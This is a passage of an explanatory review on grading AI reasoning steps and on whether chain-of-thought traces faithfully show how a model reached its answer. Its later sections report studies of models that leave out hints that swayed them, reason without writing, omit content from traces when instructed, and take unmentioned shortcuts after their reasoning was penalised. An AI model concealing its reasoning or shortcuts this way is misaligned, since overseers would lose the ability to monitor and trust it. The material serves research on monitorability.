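- **The steps:** how they divided the text, and how many steps each model wrote on average.
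- **The labels:** what counts as wrong, who judged it, and how they treated steps that depend on, repair or abandon an earlier mistake.
- **The formula:** every weight, cap and deduction, with the scores before and after deductions.
- **The marking scheme, if there is one:** its full text, who wrote it, and how it treats other valid routes.
- **The responses included:** whether the average covers all responses or only those with right answers, and what happened to empty or unreadable ones. Chapra and colleagues, for example, treated unreadable responses as missing data when they estimated step accuracy.
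- **The distribution:** the share of solutions with no errors or full marks, alongside the average.

Publishing the individual labels also lets readers apply a different scoring rule. Someone choosing a model to write proofs may care only about flawless solutions, while a teacher who wants to find where students need help may look for the first error.

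## How far graders of steps can be trusted

The formulas in the previous section all start from judgments on steps, and those judgments can be wrong. A grader that misses errors makes a model's reasoning look sounder than it is, and one that rejects valid steps makes it look worse. A grader's sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions (or steps) that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes.

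| Grader | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Read the solution, often with a reference or marking scheme | Can follow an unfamiliar route | Slow and costly, and they disagree on hard cases |
| Language models | Take in the problem, solution and instructions, and write a verdict | Fast, and can explain the verdict | Often pass flawed work that looks convincing |
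| Process reward models | Give each step a score | Practical for scoring many solutions | Depend heavily on their training labels |
| Proof checkers | Test a proof in a formal language against fixed rules | Reject every invalid inference | Need a formal version of the problem and the proof |

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its marks with those of experts. The simplest measure is the share of identical marks, but it treats a 6 in place of a 7 as no better than a 0 in place of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

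κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same proof) / (average squared difference when the marks are paired at random)

As with other forms of kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. This invented example uses the olympiad scale of 0 to 7:

| Proof | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

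Grader A matches the expert on two proofs and is one point off on the other two, so the average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing each of the expert's marks with each of A's gives 16 pairs with an average squared difference of 11.5. κ is therefore 1 − 0.5/11.5 = 0.96. Grader B matches the expert on three proofs but gives full marks to a worthless one. Its average squared difference is 12.25, against 14.5 for random pairing, so κ is 0.16.

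Many studies report Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. It is unaffected when a grader is too lenient by the same amount every time. If an expert gives 0, 2, 3 and 5 and a grader gives 2, 4, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, while κ is 0.62.

Kappa depends on the spread of the marks. If almost every proof deserves a similar mark, randomly paired marks already differ little, so minor disagreements lower κ a lot. This makes κ values from different sets of proofs hard to compare.

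### ProcessBench: finding the first error

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of step graders, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and the solutions come from twelve open models. A grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

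One problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gives cos 28°. The correct answer is n = 152. The grader has to identify the third step as the error.

Experts also found the task difficult. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated so often that Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more were added. The researchers kept a solution only when three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30%. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. ProcessBench scores probably overstate graders' accuracy somewhat, because the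 most disputed solutions were removed.

Graders cannot judge steps well by looking only at the final answer. Experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Some of the increase may be because a missing justification counts as an error.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on sound solutions, *a*, and its accuracy on flawed ones, *b*, so F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). A grader that is right on 90% of sound solutions and 60% of flawed ones has an F1 of 72%, a little below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference is much larger when the two accuracies are further apart. A grader that passes everything is right on every sound solution and no flawed one, so its ordinary average is 50% but its F1 is 0.

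A grader's accuracy on flawed solutions can be lower than its sensitivity, because it gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step.

In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had an average F1 of 87.9%. GPT-4o got 61.9%, a process reward model that the researchers trained on PRM800K got 56.5%, and Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, got 31.5%. Math-Shepherd's training labels were automatic estimates of how often each step leads to the right answer, so a wrong step can get a high score if the final answer is still right.

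Good step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains process reward models with fewer labels. Its model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025, on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more step labels, had the best overall score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models without human labels, and they beat a language model used as a judge by 8 points of F1 on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. It also reports that finding the error in a flawed solution is generally harder than recognising a sound one.

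### PRMBench: nine categories

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test which kinds of error a grader misses, which ProcessBench scores don't show. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular flaws. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct.

| Group | Category | What the grader has to do |
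|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | Notice a step that adds nothing |
| Simplicity | Circular logic | Notice reasoning that returns to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Notice a statement that contradicts established facts |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Notice two steps that contradict each other |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | Notice a rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
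| Soundness | Confidence invariance | Notice a false statement made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | Missing prerequisites | Notice that a necessary condition is absent |
| Sensitivity | Deception | Notice a small change that makes a plausible step false |
| Sensitivity | Multiple solutions | Accept different correct solutions to one problem |

The main score averages two F1 values, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The first combines the share of steps labelled wrong that are actually wrong with the share of all wrong steps that the grader finds. The second does the same for correct steps. ProcessBench also reports an F1 score but calculates it differently, so a 70 on one test is not equivalent to a 70 on the other.

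People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, the best models in the 2025 tests scored 68.8, and random labelling would score 50. Process reward models had particular difficulty with redundancy and circular logic. The strongest of them, the largest version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, averaged 73.9 on soundness but 54.6 on simplicity, probably because a redundant step can still be true and these models are trained to recognise correct steps.

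Some graders accepted most steps, whether right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. A process reward model trained for medicine erred the other way in *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies the same scoring to medical reasoning. It caught 83.8% of wrong steps but flagged so many correct ones that it scored only 56.1. The best general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 75.4.

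Comparisons on PRMBench are also limited because its cases come from PRM800K, and a process reward model trained on that collection may already have seen the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore leaves such models out of its PRMBench results.

PRMBench scores also did not predict how well graders selected right answers. When Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each choose one of eight solutions, Math-Shepherd did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (74.3% against 73.4%), although it scored 47.0 on PRMBench and the Qwen model scored 65.5. Song and colleagues think this suggests that the models are poor at detecting false positives. But the seven models' accuracies at selecting answers were all within 2.4 points of one another, so the experiment could hardly have shown a strong relationship.

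### PRIME: judging answers and derivations

Language models can judge a final answer more reliably than the argument for it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, assembled 2,530 responses to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen experts labelled whether each final answer was right and whether the whole response was sound. To select difficult cases, the researchers had an open OpenAI model judge each response eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied.

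| Grader | Agreement on the final answer | Agreement on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to check answers | 88.7% | 73.3% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before giving its verdict, its agreement rose by less than 4 points on the answer and by 9 points on the whole response. Newer models have since replaced the general models in the table.

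The figures for whole responses are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues report that right answers with a flawed derivation make up about 17% of the final set. If that share is right, a grader that judged every final answer perfectly but ignored the derivations would agree with the experts about 83% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning did worse than that, and the best grader did less than 6 percentage points better.

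These percentages don't describe ordinary grading, because the researchers removed the cases that their selection model found easy. They still seem useful, because when Wang and colleagues used different graders to train a model, the graders' accuracy on PRIME closely predicted how much the model improved (R² above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Proofs are harder to grade because the grader also has to decide how much an error matters. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, from October 2026, tests this with 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. The researchers took correct solutions and planted errors that should reduce each one to a chosen mark under the marking scheme. Two experts then marked the solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a weighted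 kappa of 0.76.

No model matched that agreement. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, a threshold some researchers use for automatic scoring in education. Without either, the best model reached 0.53, because a grader has to work out what a correct proof requires.

The reference and the scheme helped on average, but they misled some graders badly. One geometry solution made several false or unproven claims, and experts gave it 2 points out of 7. Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, marked it 16 times without the reference or scheme and gave an average of 1.94. It identified the main errors, including a claim that a certain quadrilateral is always a rectangle. With both the reference and the scheme, it gave 7 every time. One line of the scheme awards points for proving that a point M is the centre of a particular circle. The solution claimed to prove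 this, and the model gave it the points.

The researchers think the scheme encouraged the model to look for each item separately, without checking whether the steps behind it were sound. They report that larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better at taking an early error into account when marking later items. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro gave a majority mark of 6 to a solution that experts marked 0. The solution started with the wrong graph, so its later use of a theorem about that graph proved nothing.

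Repeating the grading and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem, because a vote can remove random variation but not an error that occurs nearly every time. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and its 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions.

The researchers got better results by having the model write the best case for every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which case was most convincing. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average excess to about 0.3 points. Part of the gain may come from added strictness, because the procedure assigns the lower mark when two cases are equally convincing.

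Planted errors also appear to be harder to find than the errors models make themselves. Given a reference and a marking scheme, Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of 0.36 on solutions with planted errors and 0.80 on ProofBench, where models wrote the proofs from scratch. A planted error leaves most of a correct proof intact, so the solution still looks right. The spread of marks in the two sets may also affect the comparison. Either way, a grader that does well on one set of proofs may do poorly on another.

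### Lenient and harsh graders

*QEDBENCH* is a larger test at university level. Five models attempted 272 proof problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with a third expert settling disagreements. Seven language models then marked the same proofs. A mark of at least 0.9 counts as a pass.

Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Some models passed many more. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of the proofs that experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the best grader overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed.

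The bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts, apparently because they penalised solvers for omitting routine steps, which the experts allowed. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Graders showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own company.

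The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalises the use of advanced theorems without proof. The experts had not used this scheme, so a model that followed it closely should have agreed with them less. But the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' marks only fell from 0.69 to 0.67, which suggests that the model mostly did not apply the stricter scheme.

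Instructions can have a large effect in other settings. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), Sapkota and Murshed had six models mark about 28 students' answers to a seven-question university exam. The models were sometimes too harsh at first, and telling them to give credit for valid partial reasoning reduced the average error of all six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its totals became a worse guide to which students had done better.

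### Accurate averages and inaccurate marks

The results for IMO-ProofBench, part of the IMO-Bench suite, seem much more encouraging. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, experts and an automatic grader marked 840 proofs, one from each of 14 models on each of 60 problems. The grader used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines. The models' average marks from the grader and from experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

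The same researchers gave models 1,000 single proofs to sort into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

Both results can hold because averaging removes much of the random error. Suppose the error in a single mark has a standard deviation of 2 points and is independent from one proof to the next. Averaging over 30 proofs reduces that standard deviation to 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The models' expert averages on the basic problems ranged from less than 1 point to more than 5, so errors of that size would hardly change the ranking. Adding a point to every mark, as a consistently lenient grader might, would change neither the ranking nor the correlation.

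The graders also had different help in the two tests. In the test with 1,000 proofs, the models had no reference solution or guidelines, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gap between the results.

A high correlation across very different models is weaker evidence that the automatic grader can reliably compare two similar ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems fell to 0.87. The grader sometimes overlooked serious logical errors and sometimes penalised correct but unusual solutions. A model that often solves problems in unusual ways could therefore lose marks on many of them, and averaging wouldn't remove that bias. The researchers used expert marks for their main results and recommend that people check individual marks.

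### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

When a study reports the share of solutions that a grader flagged, that share mixes real errors with false alarms. If the true share of flawed solutions is *t*, then

flagged rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

The first part counts flawed solutions that the grader caught, and the second counts sound ones that it wrongly rejected. Solving for *t* gives

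true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader catches 60% of flawed solutions (a sensitivity of 0.6) and flags 16% of all solutions. If it accepts 90% of sound solutions (a specificity of 0.90), the true rate of flawed solutions is 0.06/0.50, or 12%. If it accepts 98% of them, the true rate is 0.14/0.58, or about 24%, which is twice as high.

The QEDBench results show how two kinds of mistake can cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other model's pass rate. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, so its sensitivity was 0.604 and its specificity 0.877. It failed 27.8% of the proofs overall, and applying the formula corrects this to about 32%, which matches the share that experts failed.

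The close match in pass rates depended on the share of flawed proofs in that set. With the same sensitivity and specificity, DeepSeek-V3 would flag about 17% of proofs in a set where 10% were flawed, and about 41% in a set where 60% were flawed. It would therefore make a strong model look worse than it is and a weak model look better, and a real gap of 50 points between them would appear as 24.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers need to measure both on solutions like those under study, using the same definition of a flaw, because a grader that does well on school arithmetic may miss most errors in combinatorics. If these rates differ between two models' solutions, researchers need to measure them separately for each model. The formula also magnifies uncertainty when the grader is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up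 to 1.5, an error of 2 points in the flagged rate becomes an error of 4 points in the result. If they add up to 1, the grader flags sound and flawed solutions equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because it doesn't rely on judgment. In Lean, a widely used formal language for mathematics, the author writes definitions, assumptions and inferences in an exact form. A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof follows from the axioms by the language's rules, so confident wording and attractive typesetting don't affect the result.

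Lean also lets an author put a placeholder where part of a proof is missing. Whoever runs the check has to confirm that the final version contains no placeholders and uses no extra axioms. If it meets both conditions and the kernel works correctly, the formal theorem follows.

People still have to decide whether the theorem written in Lean matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal version states that for every whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. If the translator instead writes that there is some whole number n with a prime larger than it, one example proves the statement, since 3 is a prime larger than 2. Lean would accept proofs of both versions, although the second is trivial.

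Other mistakes are harder to see. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from ordinary mathematics can change its meaning. If a translator includes assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the theorem even though nothing can satisfy its assumptions.

Most models write their solutions in ordinary language, so a person or another model has to translate them into Lean before Lean can check them. The translator may fill a gap in the argument, and the finished proof would then establish the theorem without showing that the original solution was complete. If the check fails, the fault may lie in the translation rather than the solution. *QEDBENCH* notes that the cost of translation limits the size of formal datasets.

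A checker also doesn't determine how many points an incomplete proof deserves. It can report which part fails, but a marker has to judge whether the gap is minor or the main idea is missing. Outside pure mathematics, much of the difficulty is in translating the problem into Lean, because Lean can check the arithmetic in a word problem but not whether that arithmetic is right for the problem.

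## Whether the written steps are the ones the model used

The validity of a trace's steps is separate from its faithfulness, which is whether it shows what the model actually relied on. A proof that passes Lean is valid no matter how the model found it. Similarly, when a grader marks a solution as sound, the mark describes the text, and the model may have reached its answer in another way.

### Valid steps and faithful steps

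The tank problem, whose answer is 60 litres, can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | The model works out 40, 80, 20 and 60, each from the one before | The model remembers the answer 60 from its training, then writes 40, 80, 20 and 60 to lead up to it |
| Flawed steps | The model works out 40, 80 and 20, miscalculates 80 − 20 as 50, and answers 50 | The model copies 60 from a note in the prompt, then writes response C, whose two errors cancel out to give 60 |

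The two traces with valid steps are identical, and a grader would correctly mark every step in both as valid. Labels for valid steps, like those in PRM800K, therefore can't establish faithfulness by themselves. Establishing it requires evidence about the model, such as how its answer changes when someone edits the trace.

A trace with errors can be more useful than a correct one if it shows the steps the model used. For example, if the model miscalculated 80 − 20, the trace shows a developer what went wrong. But if the model copied the answer from a note, correcting the errors in the trace would not address the cause of the answer.

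In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to label individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. They collected answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts labelled each trace.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

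These counts compare faithfulness with whether the final answer was right, not with whether the steps were valid. About 23% of the right answers had a trace labelled unfaithful, and 48% of the wrong answers had one labelled faithful.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge a basic weakness in the labels, which is that nobody could observe the models' actual reasoning. The experts instead looked for signs in the text, most commonly skipped steps (24%) and one-sided explanations (20%). A step grader might mark some of the same things as flaws, and a careful trace that the model wrote after reaching its answer might show none of them. The experts' final agreement was high (kappa 0.81 to 0.97), but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

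The experts seem to have looked for more than mistakes. Shen and colleagues compared the experts' labels with those of two language-model judges, one that checked each step for errors and one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole trace. The faithfulness judge matched the experts better in 14 of 16 comparisons. But both judges read the same text as the experts, so a trace that misled the experts could also mislead the judges.

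### Four tests

Other researchers change the trace or the question and check how the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace mentioned using it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

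Here is how the tests would work on a model that wrote response A:

1. **Cut the trace short.** The researcher keeps only "A third of 120 is 40. That leaves 80" and makes the model answer immediately.
2. **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes the first line to "A third of 120 is 30" and lets the model continue from there. A model that builds on this line will get 90, then 22.5, then 67.5.
3. **Paraphrase the trace.** The researcher rewords each line without changing its meaning, then asks for the answer.
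4. **Plant a hint.** The researcher leaves the trace alone but adds to the question that a professor believes the answer is 50. If the model's answer changes from 60 to 50, the researcher checks whether the new trace mentions the professor.

Each result supports a fairly narrow conclusion:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model already answers 60 when the trace stops early | It did not need the remaining lines to reach 60 | Whether it used them anyway, for example to check the answer |
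| The answer changes when the trace stops early | The missing lines made a difference | Whether their content mattered or just the extra computation |
| An inserted mistake changes the answer to 67.5 | The model relied on the altered line | Whether it relied on the others |
| An inserted mistake does not change the answer | The altered line did not determine the answer | Whether the model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
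| Paraphrasing does not change the answer | The exact wording was not essential | Whether the model used the trace at all |
| The answer follows the hint, and the trace omits it | The trace leaves out something that affected the answer | Whether the model used the steps that it did write |
| The answer follows the hint, and the trace acknowledges it | The model disclosed this influence | Whether there were others |

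Inserting a mistake works best as a test when each step depends closely on the one before. Shen and colleagues used this test to predict their experts' labels and scored it with F1, which here balances missed cases against false alarms. For traces by Qwen2.5-7B, the test scored 59.2 out of 100 on mathematics but 38.5 on questions about general facts. They explain that the altered step in a factual answer is often a side remark, so the researcher learns little from changing it.

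### Cutting traces short

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the first test after every sentence of a trace. Each time, they closed the trace and made the model answer, to track how its answer changed. Their main result is that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

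The 32% is an average over four very different tasks. A model's answer sometimes flips for a sentence or two and then flips back, so Datta and colleagues also counted changes after filtering out these brief flips.

| Task | Queries with any change of answer | After filtering out brief flips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
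| Mathematics with numeric answers | 80.6% | 76.5% |

The average is low partly because the model almost never changed its choice of tool. But it changed its answer on more than three quarters of the mathematics problems, the kind that most collections of step labels cover, so most of these answers weren't fixed before the model began to write.

Across the tasks and models, roughly half of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed. On harder tests, including AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, the share was 32% to 67%.

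The paper's title suggests that this late text explains a decision the model has already made. Some of it probably does, but a solver who gets 60 and then confirms it by another method also writes text that leaves the answer unchanged. That check is part of the reasoning, because it could have found a mistake. The test can't distinguish a successful check from an explanation of a decision already made.

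An early answer may also be a guess. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the option that the model gave the highest probability, even if the margin was small. With four options, a random guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used a simpler version of the test on 100 GSM8K problems. The model answered each problem once with written reasoning and once without, and the trace counted as faithful if the two answers differed. This rule gives odd results on easy problems. It would fail a model that can solve the tank problem without writing anything, even if the trace describes exactly how the model calculates, and it would pass a model that knows the right answer but makes a mistake in its written work.

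Mehta's figures suggest that the score is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 with one attempt per problem to 0.89 with five. The test scores each attempt separately, so more attempts should not change the average much. The jump is more likely a measurement problem than a change in how the model reasons. Mehta also notes that the test shows whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it caused the answer.

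### Planting a hint

The largest of these experiments, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered each one six more times with different kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted option, and Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

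Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and a false claim that they had chosen the same answer before in only 35.5%.

The results also depended on how the traces were judged. Young's second method searched each trace for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second method but seventh under the first.

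The percentages probably differ because the methods measured different things. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then gives other grounds for its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. Neither definition is obviously wrong, but if a study reports only one of these percentages, the same traces can look either fairly open or almost completely open, depending on which one it reports.

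Results are just as hard to compare between studies. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Some switches in answer may also have been random, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. Young used settings that limit random variation but did not measure how much remained.

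In a more basic objection, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful, because a hint can affect the steps in a trace without being mentioned. Suppose the professor's suggestion of 50 leads the model to miscalculate 80 − 20 as 50. The trace omits the suggestion but shows the miscalculation that produces the answer.

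A researcher can check for this by giving the model the original question without the hint, followed by the trace from the hinted run. If the model answers 50 again, the hint's influence passed through the written steps. If it answers 60, the hint probably affected the answer directly.

The objection is sound, and it limits what the hint test can show. When a model doesn't mention a hint, its trace omits a cause of the answer, but the model may still have used the steps it wrote. The omission still matters because someone reading the trace would attribute the wrong answer to a subtraction error and not learn that the model tends to adopt answers attributed to professors.

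### Faithfulness and right answers

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) tested whether faithful traces lead to right answers more often, in which case accuracy could stand in for faithfulness. The test used a measure based on how steps depend on one another.

They first had a language model work out which earlier steps each step needs. In response A, "A quarter of 80 is 20" needs only "That leaves 80". They then measured how strongly the model's prediction of each step depended on the steps it needs and on the other earlier steps. The unfaithfulness score is

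D₁ / (D₁ + D₂),

where D₂ is the dependence on the steps that a step needs, and D₁ is the additional dependence on the rest. If the model's prediction of "A quarter of 80 is 20" also depended heavily on the line "A third of 120 is 40", the score would go up, because the written argument doesn't account for that dependence.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. As they expected, the score for the final answer rose, from 0.031 to 0.050 on MATH and from 0.029 to 0.062 on a set of olympiad problems.

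They then compared the scores of right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that wrong answers tend to have higher unfaithfulness scores, and 0 means no tendency either way. These are the results for their largest model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Score for the whole trace | Score for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.188 | −0.124 |
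| Omni-MATH-2 (olympiad problems) | 0.147 | −0.121 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | −0.181 | 0.253 |

The values are small, and each column has both positive and negative ones. Wrong answers tended to come with more faithful traces on linked facts and less faithful traces on mathematics. The other four models showed no consistent pattern either. The score for the final answer tracked the model's uncertainty better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets.

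This is good evidence against using accuracy as a substitute for this measure. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness in general, because the measure only covers how parts of the text depend on one another. If a model remembered the answer and wrote an argument to fit it, each step could still depend on the right earlier steps, and the trace could score well. The models were also fairly small, and none was a reasoning model.

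### Hidden traces and unwritten reasoning

Most of these tests require the raw trace, and often a way to edit it and let the model continue. Researchers outside the AI companies often have neither. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the companies' documentation in May 2026 and reported that several of Anthropic's newest models returned no reasoning text by default, while Google let users of one of its developer platforms view the model's thinking in a console.

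An outsider who can read only a model's final responses can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes, but has less text in which to look for an acknowledgement. In Young's data, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a response can also leave out the hint because it is meant to be short.

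Summaries create a similar problem. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have left it out of the trace, or the separate model that wrote the summary may have dropped it.

Even full access to traces doesn't show how a model reached its answer if it reasoned without writing. There used to be a reasonable argument for trusting traces on hard problems. It was that a model that can't solve a problem in a single pass has to write down partial results, so the harder the problem, the more of its reasoning should appear in the text.

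That argument is weaker for the latest models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

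A model with that ability could probably solve many GSM8K and MATH problems without written steps. If it writes a flawless solution to one of these problems, a grader can confirm that the solution is valid but can no longer conclude that the model needed to write it out.

AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although this is still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

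Both abilities may grow as developers improve their models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when developers make some changes to the network's design. Models can gain more control over what they write in their traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, or through training on text written by other models. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well others can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through traces to become harder.

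### Training on step grades

The grading described so far measures a model without changing how it writes. Lightman and colleagues, for example, used their step scores to choose among finished solutions. A developer can also use step grades to train the model, which makes it more likely to write text that scores well. Its score can then improve because it stops making a mistake or because it stops writing the mistake down. Either way, the flawed step disappears from the trace, so a grader who reads only the trace can't tell which happened.

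*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the traces would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

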